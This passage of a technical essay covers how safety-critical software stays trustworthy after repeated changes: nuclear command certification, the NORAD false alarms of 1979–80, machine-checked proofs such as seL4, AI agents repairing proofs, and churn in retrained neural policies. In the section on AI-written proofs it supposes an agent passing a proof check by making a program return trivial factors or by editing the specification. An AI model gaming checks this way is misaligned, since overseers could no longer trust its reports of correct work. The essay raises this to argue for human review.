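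The Safety Center can also order a new cross-check of nuclear critical software that nobody has edited, because of accumulated changes to the programs around it. This is sensible because small doubts add up over a long series of changes. But the manual does not set a number of changes that triggers the new check, so it depends on someone at the Safety Center noticing the accumulation.

As in civil aviation, the rules make allowances for old software. Where developers can't meet the current standards, they may modify a certified program under the standard that applied when it was first written.

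A human action sometimes takes the place of evidence about software. A weapon system must receive two separate human affirmations that nobody could give by accident before it sends the final launch or release signal. The manual exempts the mission-planning software bomber crews use to prepare targeting data, because an operator shows intent by entering the data into the weapon system. If the planning software gave the wrong coordinates and the operator entered them accurately, the weapon would go to the wrong place even though every certified component worked correctly.

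The manual's list of software that needs certification covers targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorising and monitoring, but does not mention attack warning. The rules therefore protect the steps between a person's decision and the weapon, without protecting the decision from bad information.

### What stays secret

The Air Force publishes these rules on its website, but outsiders do not know how many changes developers submit each year, how many faults the cross-check teams find, or how often the Safety Center turns a release down.

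Some of the secrecy protects the cross-check itself, since a saboteur who knew the team's tests could write code that passed them. The Department of Defense applied the same reasoning in a 1996 manual on unauthorised launch analyses, which examine how people might defeat a weapon's safeguards. Analysts had to update these reports as the weapon system was modified, and officials could share them only on a strict "need to know" basis.

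Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn from the record. When a civil aviation regulator withdraws an update, airlines and journalists soon know. But if a cross-check team found a dangerous error in every tenth release of nuclear command software, the public record would look just as it does now. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the good record is due to the cross-check, careful developers or luck.

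### Floppy disks and changing code

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) sends orders and other messages to American nuclear forces. In a 2016 report on ageing government computers, the GAO gave the system's age as 53 years. SACCS ran on IBM Series/1 computers, a 1970s model, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Spare parts were hard to find because manufacturers had stopped making them.

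Programmers seem to have kept changing the SACCS software, although the report made the system famous as one that nobody dared to touch. In October 2019 the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that young Air Force programmers at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska regularly updated the code, and that technicians repaired old circuit boards by hand. So SACCS fits the first half of the argument, that new people keep changing old software, though the Air Force has not published the program's size or version history.

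By June 2019 the Air Force had replaced the floppy disks with what it called a highly secure solid-state storage system. The officer in charge of SACCS said that nobody can hack a system that has no internet address. Such isolation protects old software from attackers and reduces the need for security patches, which force many other owners to change their programs.

New storage can bring new software. Flash memory wears out when a computer writes to the same place too often, so a small controller usually moves the data around to spread the wear. The Air Force's manual restricts this for data that can affect critical signals, because the address of each item keeps changing, which makes earlier checks less reliable. Developers may do it only if they test every possible combination of addresses, or if the program reads the memory only at startup. SACCS may not fall under this rule, and press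 accounts of its new storage don't describe how it handles wear.

More is public about the computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the system had 84 computers and over 10 million instructions. Planning began in 1966, and eight contractors and four Air Force contracting offices helped build it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to respond in real time. NORAD spent nearly a quarter of its software budget making the standard software fast enough, and had to postpone 49 warning requirements.

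NORAD's staff were therefore changing a large, unfinished program in the same years that they relied on it for warning.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

GAO listed five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when NORAD called a threat assessment conference, at which senior officers decide whether an attack is real.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile launch and its point of impact | A radar saw an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit |
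| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data entered the live system |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might reach the United States | A real Soviet training launch |
| 3 June 1980 | Attacks by varying numbers of missiles | A faulty component in a communications computer |
| 6 June 1980 | The same kind of attack | The same component |

In November 1979, a test tape of simulated attack data ran on a computer that someone had mistakenly connected to the live warning system. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that the resulting alert lasted six minutes and that ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the United States and Canada.

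The alert of 3 June 1980 began at 1:26 a.m. at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Its screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and more 18 seconds later. NORAD told the command by telephone that it had seen no launches. The screens cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles, and a separate display at the Pentagon began to show missiles from submarines.

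About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The duty officers at the three headquarters cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment unchanged, hoping the fault would recur, and it did so three days later.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages, which had the same form as real attack warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero. When the chip failed, the computer put random digits in place of the zeros.

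Borning notes that the messages had none of the standard protection against errors. One simple protection is a check digit. Suppose each message gave the number of missiles as three digits, followed by their sum. A normal filler message would be 000 with a check digit of 0. If a fault changed the number to 200, the receiving computer would add the digits, get 2 instead of 0, and reject the message.

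This works only if a computer calculates the check digit before the number reaches the faulty chip. Otherwise the computer would send 200 with a check digit of 2, and the message would pass the check. NORAD's correction met this condition because its new programs traced each message through every stage of preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input. NORAD also replaced the filler with ordinary test messages, so that a corrupted one would no longer look like an attack, and added a screen that showed its own staff what the other command posts were receiving.

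### Whether a software change was to blame

Neither GAO nor Borning traces any of these alerts to a change in the software. GAO blamed the three preventable ones on procedural mistakes and software that did not check outgoing messages well enough. The missing check was a weakness in the design, and there is no published evidence that an earlier version had included it.

The November 1979 alert was indirectly linked to software changes. Engineers have to test a program whenever they change it, and NORAD had nowhere to test except on the same computers that watched for missiles, which put the live system at risk. NORAD then built a separate $16 million facility for developing and testing software.

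An older false alarm had the same kind of cause as the Warsaw accident. On 5 October 1960, a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty because the people who specified the system had not thought about the moon.

People stopped the alerts by comparing one source of information with another. In June 1980 the officers had reason to doubt the warning because NORAD's own sensors showed nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and screens at different headquarters showed different attacks. Borning adds that NORAD's procedures required confirmation from an independent system, such as radars that would detect the missiles in flight, and that the officers had enough time to notice that a computer was at fault.

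GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the alerts, while Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Both judgements can be true, because starting the engines of 100 bombers is a serious reaction but far short of an attack. Borning was more concerned that Soviet observers might see such preparations and put their own forces on alert, which could in turn alarm the Americans.

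The corrections dealt only with the known causes. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the summary of the 1985 testimony, notes that false events were still occurring.

### What the absence of a launch shows

Nuclear command software must never launch a weapon without an order, and it must carry out a valid order when one comes. The record of no accidental launches is evidence only about the first requirement, since a system that had broken down completely would also have no accidental launches.

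The Air Force's manual separates reliability from safety in much the same way. If a crew gives a command to use a weapon and the software fails to pass it on, that is generally a reliability problem, but failing to cancel a command the crew has withdrawn is a safety problem. No president has ever ordered a nuclear strike with the present systems, so the only evidence that they would carry out such an order comes from exercises and test launches.

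There have also been few real tests on the other side. Taken alone, five serious alerts without a launch show only that the chance of a launch per alert was below about 45%, at 95% confidence. The forty-odd years without a launch since 1980 are weaker evidence than they seem, because on most days nothing happened that could have led to one.

The record also reflects both how well the software performed and how well people checked its warnings. The rate of mistaken launches is roughly the rate of false warnings multiplied by the chance that people believe a false warning and act on it. Between November 1979 and June 1980, a human error and a failed chip caused three false warnings, a rate of about five a year.

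If the warnings had continued at that rate, and officers and leaders had acted on one in 1,000, there would have been a mistaken launch about every 200 years. If they had acted on one in 20, there would have been one every four years. Those seven months were probably worse than usual, but the calculation shows that very unreliable software can go decades without causing a launch. Mistaken launches were avoided largely because of the people and the second source of information.

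Those people might also perform worse in a crisis. Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received four alarming reports, including ones of unidentified jets over Turkey and 100 Soviet fighters over Syria. All four were mistaken or had innocent explanations. The supposed jets, for example, were a flock of swans. An officer who received a false missile warning on such a night would have had more reason to believe it.

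When Borning wrote in 1987, the missile attack conference, the highest level of conference in the warning system, had never met. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time. Their records came from calm periods, and there is no good reason to assume that those records would hold in a war.

The list of failures is also incomplete. The press learned of the American false alerts through leaks, and the Pentagon admitted that it would not otherwise have made them public. Borning could not find out whether the Soviet Union had suffered similar failures. It had: in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a small American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The story became widely known only in the 1990s.

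There is also evidence that the computers failed in other ways. *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, a 1981 press report in Papers Past, cited officials who claimed that the wider military command network had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade. The claim needs caution because the officials were unnamed, but it came from inside the government. The network's defenders could point at the time to the same absence of accidental launches.

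The history still supports confining dangerous functions. A narrow path from a human decision to the weapon, an independent team that rechecks the path after changes, and people who compare separate sources before acting are all sensible protections. They work even when other software fails, as it did in 1980. But these protections are outside the code, and the history does not show whether the code itself was any better after many changes than the telephone or aircraft software in earlier examples.

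### Replacing the old systems

The United States is now replacing much of its nuclear equipment, and its past replacements of nuclear command software have gone badly. NORAD planned to have its improved computers working in 1976, but by 1981 it expected them that November. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of any of the five programmes to modernise the warning system was in operation after almost eight years of work. In 1991, GAO reported that new NORAD computers would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress. The Air Force had postponed some requirements to stay within its near-term budget and schedule, which left more work and risk for later.

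The largest current programme on land is Sentinel, which will replace the Minuteman III missile along with its launch centres and the software that runs them. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Sentinel would cost about $141 billion, 81% more than its earlier estimate, and decided to restructure the programme. In September 2025 the GAO reported that the Air Force might have to keep using Minuteman III until 2050, about 80 years after the missile entered service.

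The sizes of the old and new programs are not public, but the new ones are almost certainly larger, since modern systems must encrypt, monitor and report far more than those of the 1960s. The old software's record does not automatically apply to the new code, and most of the evidence about the old software is secret.

The rules are also being rewritten. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite AFMAN 91-119, during the biggest nuclear modernisation in decades. The Air Force expected to publish the new edition later that year. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Safety Center's weapons division, promised the programme offices that his team would help their systems meet the standards "without slowing you down".

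Speeding up the checks through automation or clearer rules would help, but taking time from the cross-check would be dangerous, because its value depends on a second team having enough time to understand the code. That team will soon have more work, since the Air Force will have to keep changing and certifying the old software alongside the new while Sentinel replaces Minuteman III. Each year, fewer people will know the old software well.

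## Whether proofs can keep pace with the code

A machine-checked proof does not depend on anyone remembering how a program works, which makes it attractive for software that stays in use after its programmers have left. The engineers at Darlington changed a small program and proved it again, but critics had argued since 1979 that nobody could do this with a program of realistic size.

### The objection of 1979

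De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs would never get the scrutiny that leads mathematicians to believe a theorem, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them. Published mathematical proofs often contain mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Mathematicians trust a result once colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own terms and used it without running into contradictions.

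Their second argument was that the specifications of working systems change daily or hourly, and that altering a single line can wreck a program in ways nobody predicts. In their view, a researcher might spend two or three years proving a piece of software that stayed the same, but there was no reason to think the proof would carry over to a new version, "not even to a program only one single line different from the original".

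"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes an imagined programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The paper predicts that the real message would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program has flaws. It also warns that people who fail to prove a program will adjust the program and the specification until the two agree. That agreement is weaker evidence of correctness, because the two were not written independently.

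The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered them in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions. In his view, it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without proofs and an unrealistic idea of proof that only naive supporters held.

Computers have largely removed the difficulty of reading long proofs, because a program called a proof checker can go through every step of a proof that no person would finish. Whether a proof can be kept up to date as the code changes depends mostly on how much work it takes to repair, and by 2009 one research group had figures for that work.

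### A proof about a model

Even if proofs kept up with every change, they could not show that the software's model of the world was right, as Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of this model, which leaves out most of the world. A proof shows only that the program fits the specification. Smith's example was the 1960 false alarm set off by the rising moon. The designers' model did not include the moon, so the false alarm could have happened even if they had proved the software correct.

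A specification can easily miss what its author meant. Suppose a program must split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. If the programmer adds a rule that neither factor may be 1, a program can still satisfy the new specification by returning −1 and −14.

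Smith still thought proofs were useful, because attempting one forces people to spell out their model and exposes simple mistakes. He objected to the word "correctness" and wanted computer scientists to call what a proof shows "relative consistency".

When software stays in use for decades, the conditions it runs in can also change from those its proof assumed, even if the code still matches the specification. Suppose engineers had proved that the Patriot missile system's software could track a Scud for up to eight hours after start-up. The proof would have passed every night of the Gulf War, including the night when the battery at Dhahran failed to track a Scud after running for over a hundred hours.

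### What changes cost the seL4 project

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. Software of this kind enforces partitions. In 2009 a group at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a proof that seL4's C code did what its specification required.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and start-up code. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covered, compared with 67 in the example De Millo and colleagues imagined.

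Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went to tools and libraries and 11 to the kernel itself. The group estimated that it could prove a similar kernel in six person-years.

NICTA (2009) reported that testing had found 16 bugs and the proof roughly 450 more. About a third of those 450 were in the C code and the rest were in the design and the specification. Some of the C bugs occurred where programmers had forgotten to update the code after the specification changed, as with the Patriot's clock conversion.

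The developers kept changing the kernel during the project, so they could report what it cost to prove it again.

| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect | Small | Small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
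| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

For the kernel as a whole, the proof took about five times as much work as the design and code. The ratio was no higher for the new system call, or for the third change if "several" months meant at least four or five.

Adding reply capabilities took much more proof effort for the size of the change. A capability is a token that lets a program use some part of the system, and the new kind let a program answer one message and was then deleted. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and much of the proof relied on this. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about 17% as much effort as the original proof.

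The work of updating a proof depends on how many invariants a change affects. An invariant is a fact that holds before and after every operation, such as "every list in the kernel ends properly". The seL4 proof had more than 150. Suppose a kernel has 150 invariants and 50 operations. A programmer who adds one operation has to show that it preserves all 150 invariants, but one who changes 20 invariants has to show that all 50 operations preserve each new version, which takes 1,000 checks. A computer can do many of these checks alone, but people have to work on the rest.

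Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), looked for a way to predict the size of a proof. They examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, including the definitions it depends on.

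If that relation held exactly, a statement of size 10 would need 100 units of proof and one of size 20 would need 400. Two separate statements of size 10 would need only 200 in total. This is a good reason to keep the parts of a system separate, and it makes code decay more worrying. In the telephone software that Eick and colleagues studied, modules became more entangled over the years. If the same happened to a proved program, the statements about it would grow and each later change would take more work to prove.

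The seL4 developers have so far kept their proofs up to date with the code. One of them wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the team had continually updated the proofs since 2009. Most changes came from new features, simpler interfaces and better performance, because the proved code did not need the bug fixes that occupy other programmers. He called predicting how much work a new proof would take "a bit of a black art". *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team maintained the proof while extending it to the kernel's security properties and the compiled program. The extension to the compiled program covered compilation, which the first Darlington proof had left out. The project's servers now rerun the proofs when somebody proposes a change to the verified code, so developers can see what it would break before they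 accept it.

De Millo and colleagues were therefore wrong that a proof could not survive a one-line change, but they may still be right about large systems. Supporters of formal proof have estimated that verified, high-assurance software costs $200 to $400 a line. At that price, a proof of the F-35's eight million lines would cost $1.6 to $3.2 billion, and probably more because the parts of such a program interact.

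Nobody has to prove the whole of a large system, though. HACMS, a DARPA programme to make vehicles harder to hack, used the seL4 kernel to separate the programs on board. Boeing engineers who were not proof experts could then rebuild existing systems on top of the kernel. In this form of confinement, a few specialists keep the proof of a small partitioning program up to date, while many ordinary programmers change everything else.

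### Automatic checks of simpler properties

Engineers can also save effort by proving less about more code. Airbus did this with Astrée, an analysis program written by French researchers. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or calculating a number too large to store. Without running the code, it works out a range certain to contain every value a variable could take.

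Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and the program calculates 100 / (x + 1). Astrée works out that x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, so the program cannot divide by zero. If a programmer changes the formula to 100 / (x − 1), the range becomes −1 to 9, which includes zero, so Astrée raises an alarm. Its ranges are sometimes wider than necessary and cause false alarms, but it should not miss an error of the kinds it covers.

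In 2003 Astrée analysed the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, and showed that it contained no run-time errors. The program was more than 17 times the size of the proved part of seL4, and the analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer. Engineers could rerun the analysis after a change.

Astrée does not check whether a program does what it is meant to do. An analysis like Astrée's would have missed the Patriot missile system's error, because subtracting mismatched clock readings is legal arithmetic.

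The result also depends on the input ranges that engineers supply. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up soon after launch in 1996 because guidance code from Ariane 4 tried to store a number too large for the space. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. An analysis of the unchanged code would have raised an alarm if engineers had supplied Ariane 5's range of speeds, but not if they had supplied Ariane 4's.

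Avionics developers can replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis under DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published with DO-178C in 2011. They must justify every assumption and use a method that never reports a property as true when it might be false. If they analyse source code, they must also show that the compiler preserves the properties they proved, or test the compiled program. They must always run some tests on the real computer.

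A proof does not run the code, so it cannot produce coverage figures as tests do. DO-333 instead calls for evidence that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that no requirement is missing, and that the program has no unintended data flows or unnecessary code. This partly addresses Rushby's concern that replacing MC/DC with a proof might lose one of MC/DC's unstated purposes.

Amazon used automatic proofs on s2n, a program that encrypts internet connections and that many people change often. It worked with Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, to prove parts of s2n correct, including the code that checks whether anyone has tampered with a message. In 2018 the two companies described a system that reran these proofs every time a programmer changed the code.

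The tool translates a C function and its specification into formulas, and a solver searches for any input on which the two differ. The specification describes what the function returns, not how it calculates the result, so a programmer who knows nothing about proofs can rewrite the function and the old proof script will usually still work. The method suits small functions with inputs of fixed size, so it would be much harder to apply to an operating system kernel.

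### Rechecking only what a change touches

Rerunning every proof becomes slow as a program grows. Incremental verification saves time by rechecking only the parts that a change could affect. The simplest way to do this is to give each function a contract that states what must be true of its inputs and its result.

Suppose the software of a drug pump has three functions:

- DOSE calculates 0.1 mg of the drug for each kilogram of the patient's weight, which is between 40 and 150 kg. Its contract allows at most 20 mg.
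- RATE divides the dose by the length of the treatment, which is at least an hour. Its contract allows at most 20 mg an hour.
- MOTOR turns the pump at 5 revolutions a minute for each mg an hour. Its contract allows at most 100 revolutions a minute, the fastest safe speed.

A doctor asks for a stronger dose, and the programmer tries four versions.

| Version | Functions to recheck | Result |
|---|---|---|
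| 0.12 mg per kg | DOSE | Passes, because the dose is at most 18 mg |
| 0.15 mg per kg | DOSE | Fails, because the dose could be 22.5 mg |
| 0.15 mg per kg, with DOSE's limit raised to 25 mg | DOSE, RATE | RATE fails, because it could reach 25 mg an hour |
| As above, with RATE's limit raised to 25 mg an hour | DOSE, RATE, MOTOR | MOTOR fails, because it could reach 125 revolutions a minute |

The first version needs one check, no matter how large the rest of the software is. Other functions need checking only when the programmer changes a contract they rely on.

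Many programs have few contracts or none. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for a large subset of C that uses the program's structure to find the part affected by a change. It stores the program as a tree and keeps the result of its analysis at each branch. A similar tree for the sum 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 would store 6 for the first product and 20 for the second. If somebody changed the 5 to a 6, the tool would calculate 4 × 6 and add the stored 6, without repeating 2 × 3.

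Bianculli and colleagues found that their tool was about as efficient as an existing one when it checked a program from scratch, and could be faster after a change. For programs without full contracts, the gain ranged from significant to striking, depending partly on where the change fell. Unlike the information hiding at Darlington, this method does not require anyone to predict future changes, but it needs most of the program to stay the same. That may not hold when a neural network is retrained, since every weight may change.

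A certifier also has to know which parts of the safety argument a change puts out of date. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal way to work this out for families of related products, and tests it on medical devices. In one example, engineers claim that a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm. The claim depends on a computer check that found no violations, and on experts' judgement that the checked formula expresses the claim and that a clean result is enough to support it. A computer can repeat the check after each change, but an expert has to reconsider the formula if the meaning of "safe state" changes.

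Engineers still do most of this upkeep by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as costly and error-prone. They cite a survey which found that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic, so people redo work that was still valid. Their software automatically rewrites parts of the safety argument when results from one of their two verification tools change, but people still have to link the other tool's results by hand.

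### When an AI writes the proof

Coding agents can now do much of the work of repairing a proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes the best-documented case, in which OpenAI's agent Codex helped to update the proof of a garbage collector, software that finds and frees memory a program has stopped using.

This collector saves time by checking new objects in memory more often than old ones. Its original proof assumed that no old object points to a newer one, which was true as long as programs never altered an object after creating it. The team then extended the collector to programs that do alter objects. Such a program can make an old object point to a new one, and a collector that looked only at new objects might then free the new object while the program was still using it. The extended collector therefore keeps a list of these pointers.

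The change made the central assumption of the old proof false. Codex proposed replacing it with the condition that every pointer from an old object to a newer one is on the list. Wang judged this the right condition, and Codex worked out its consequences through the rest of the proof.

Codex worked from 22 April to 3 May 2026, for about 59 active hours. It ran 2,131 proof checks, and the proof files grew by almost 10,000 lines. Wang supervised it closely, giving it 415 instructions, or about one every nine minutes of active work. Codex could add lemmas freely, but it had to discuss any new or changed definition. It could not add a condition to the collector's specification without evidence that the code needed one.

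The proof checker accepted the main theorem on 29 April. On 1 May an audit found that the specification for the C code still included the assumption that no old object points to a newer one. This condition came from the original proof, not from Codex. But until the team removed it, the proof of the C code did not apply to the programs they had extended the collector to handle. A proof checker cannot detect this kind of mistake, because a theorem with an unnecessary condition is still true.

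Wang also summarises a project in which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 7,800 lines of proof for one step of a compiler in about 96 hours. It had an existing proof of a similar step to follow, and the researchers wrote none of the proof directly. People who took part in these projects wrote the reports. Wang's account does not show how much time the agent saved, because it does not compare the work with a similar repair by people alone.

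People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Rocq, the proof assistant that Wang's team used, has a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the AI makes a bad step, the program rejects it and the AI has to try again.

An AI could still change what it is proving. An agent asked to speed up Smith's factoring program without breaking its proof could make the program return 1 and C immediately, which meets the first specification. If the agent may also edit the specification, it can make almost any program pass. De Millo and colleagues raised this problem about people who adjust the program and the specification until they agree, and an agent can try thousands of adjustments.

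Human reviewers should therefore read every change to the specification, including the definitions it uses. This is much less work than reading the proof. seL4's main specification had about 4,900 lines in 2009, a fortieth of the length of the proof. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes tripled and reviewers could not keep up. If each change had come with a checked proof, reviewers could have concentrated on changes to the specifications and on matters the specifications did not cover, such as timing.

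### Bugs in verified systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems that coordinate several computers storing or processing shared data. Their main parts had been proved correct, but in 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington read and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
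| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

They found no mistakes in the proved methods of coordination, which are the hardest part to get right by testing. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice. Real networks sometimes do, which could leave the computers with inconsistent data. One of the bugs in the verification tools could make an incorrect program pass.

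These results support both Smith and the people who write proofs, since the proofs worked where they applied and the failures came from outside them. Owners who replace a computer, disk or operating system can make one of a proof's assumptions false without changing the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Owners could rerun tests like these after each replacement.

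## Why retraining a control policy is unlike editing a program

Most edits leave nearly all of a program unchanged, so engineers need to repeat only some of the tests or proofs. Retraining a learned control policy usually leaves the code that runs the neural network unchanged, but it can alter every weight in the network, and these numbers determine what the network does.

A controller with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the delivery vehicle from the earlier examples calculates a score from its speed v, in metres per second, and its distance d from the nearest obstacle, in metres. It brakes when the score is above zero:

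score = a × v − b × d

Training has set a to 2 and b to 1. The owners find that the vehicle brakes too early at loading bays. At 5 m/s it brakes 8 metres from the bay, although it could stop in 2.5 metres. The engineers mark this case as a mistake and train the controller on it. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. With a step size of 0.05, a falls by 0.05 × 5 to 1.75, and b rises by 0.05 × 8 to 1.4.

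| Situation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, bay 8 metres away | 10 − 8 = 2, so it brakes | 8.75 − 11.2 = −2.45, so it drives on |
| 20 m/s, obstacle 30 metres away | 40 − 30 = 10, so it brakes | 35 − 42 = −7, so it drives on |

At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop. The old controller braked at 40 metres, but the new one waits until 25, so a correction for loading bays has made the vehicle crash at high speed. A programmer would have added a rule for speeds below 6 m/s, which would have had no effect above that speed.

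Engineers normally train on many cases at once, and adding some high-speed cases would have kept the braking distance from shrinking so much. But they can only include cases that somebody thought of or recorded. Anyone can work out what else has changed in a policy with two weights, but nobody can do that for a policy with a million.

### Requirements, coverage and impact

The avionics process links each piece of code to a requirement, but a neural network has no such links because almost every weight contributes to almost every output. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to describe a trained system fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It adds that a trained model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

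Some of these jobs never had complete requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of seeing in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve. An engineer can write the requirement "detect the runway", but not a rule for which pixels make up a runway in fog. Labelled training images take the place of the detailed requirements, so a missing kind of image is like a missing requirement and just as hard to notice.

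Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a network but provides almost no evidence that the network is safe. In a common type of network, each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. The code for this needs little more than a loop and one decision, whether the total is above zero. In a network with 300 such nodes, a single test makes that decision 300 times, and it will almost certainly come out both true and false. One test can therefore give full MC/DC, the coverage required for the most critical aircraft software. The same test would probably give full coverage again after retraining, even if the new network were dangerous.

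An impact analysis follows links from a changed line to whatever depends on it. After retraining, engineers have no changed line to start from. They can only run the old and new networks on the same inputs and see where the outputs differ.

Methods that don't require inspecting the software's internals are less affected. Testers can count a network's failures too, and a runtime monitor like the X-62A's does not depend on how the controller works. But an assessor who wants to apply an old version's record to a new version can no longer rely on knowing what the change affected.

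### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much a policy changes during training. They used Atari video games to study reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. A network scored every possible action, and the policy preferred the one with the highest score. After each training update, the researchers measured the share of game situations in which the preferred action had changed.

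| | DoubleDQN | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 1.7 million | 5.5 million |
| Recorded moments used in each update | 32 | 2,560 |
| Situations where the preferred action changed | about 9% | about 6% |

Schaul and colleagues report that in DQN, an older system on which DoubleDQN builds, one update on 32 recorded moments typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of all situations, most of which had nothing to do with those 32 moments. They asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take. The median estimate was 1,000, but the measured number was one.

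The changes also continued after the policy had stopped improving. Late in training, a single update still altered the preferred action in about 5% of situations, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably perfect. Two versions can therefore earn the same average score but act differently in many situations.

Engineers cannot estimate the total change between two releases by multiplying 5% by the number of updates, because later updates may reverse earlier changes. Some of the changes are probably harmless, since churn fell with a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the next best. However, most changes were not swaps between actions with the same effect. The figures also come from games with at most 18 separate actions. A policy that outputs a steering angle does not choose from a list of actions, and its output may shift only slightly after each update.

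Schaul and colleagues tried to limit churn by freezing part of the network, much as a partition protects one program from another. Churn fell a great deal only when the part still being trained was linear, meaning its output was a weighted sum. Even a weighted sum can change in places nobody intended, as the two-weight controller shows.

Schaul and colleagues thought churn was partly useful, because it makes a policy try different actions during training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats it more as a problem. Many systems train one network to estimate how good each situation is and another to choose actions, and unintended changes in one network distort the next update of the other. The paper looks for ways to reduce churn. That would make two versions of a policy more alike, but engineers would still have to check every situation that mattered.

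### Better on average, worse in some cases

A new version can be more accurate overall and still fail in cases that the old version handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these cases "negative flips". The paper is about image classification, but the idea applies to any trained system whose outputs can be judged right or wrong.

Suppose an old network is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test cases and the retrained one is right on 9,600. The retrained network might have corrected 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 300 and made 200 new ones. In the second case, the negative flip rate is 2%.

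In ordinary programming, a negative flip is a failed regression test, and programmers normally expect none. A developer who found 200 failures after editing a program would not release it. Developers of neural networks, however, have often accepted some new mistakes in return for better average performance. That may be reasonable for sorting photographs, but in a collision-avoidance system all 200 failures could involve the same kind of approach, one in which pilots might have learned to trust the system.

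Yan and colleagues trained the new network partly to imitate the old one, giving more weight to cases the old one had answered correctly. Training it to imitate several networks together reduced the flips further without making it less accurate.

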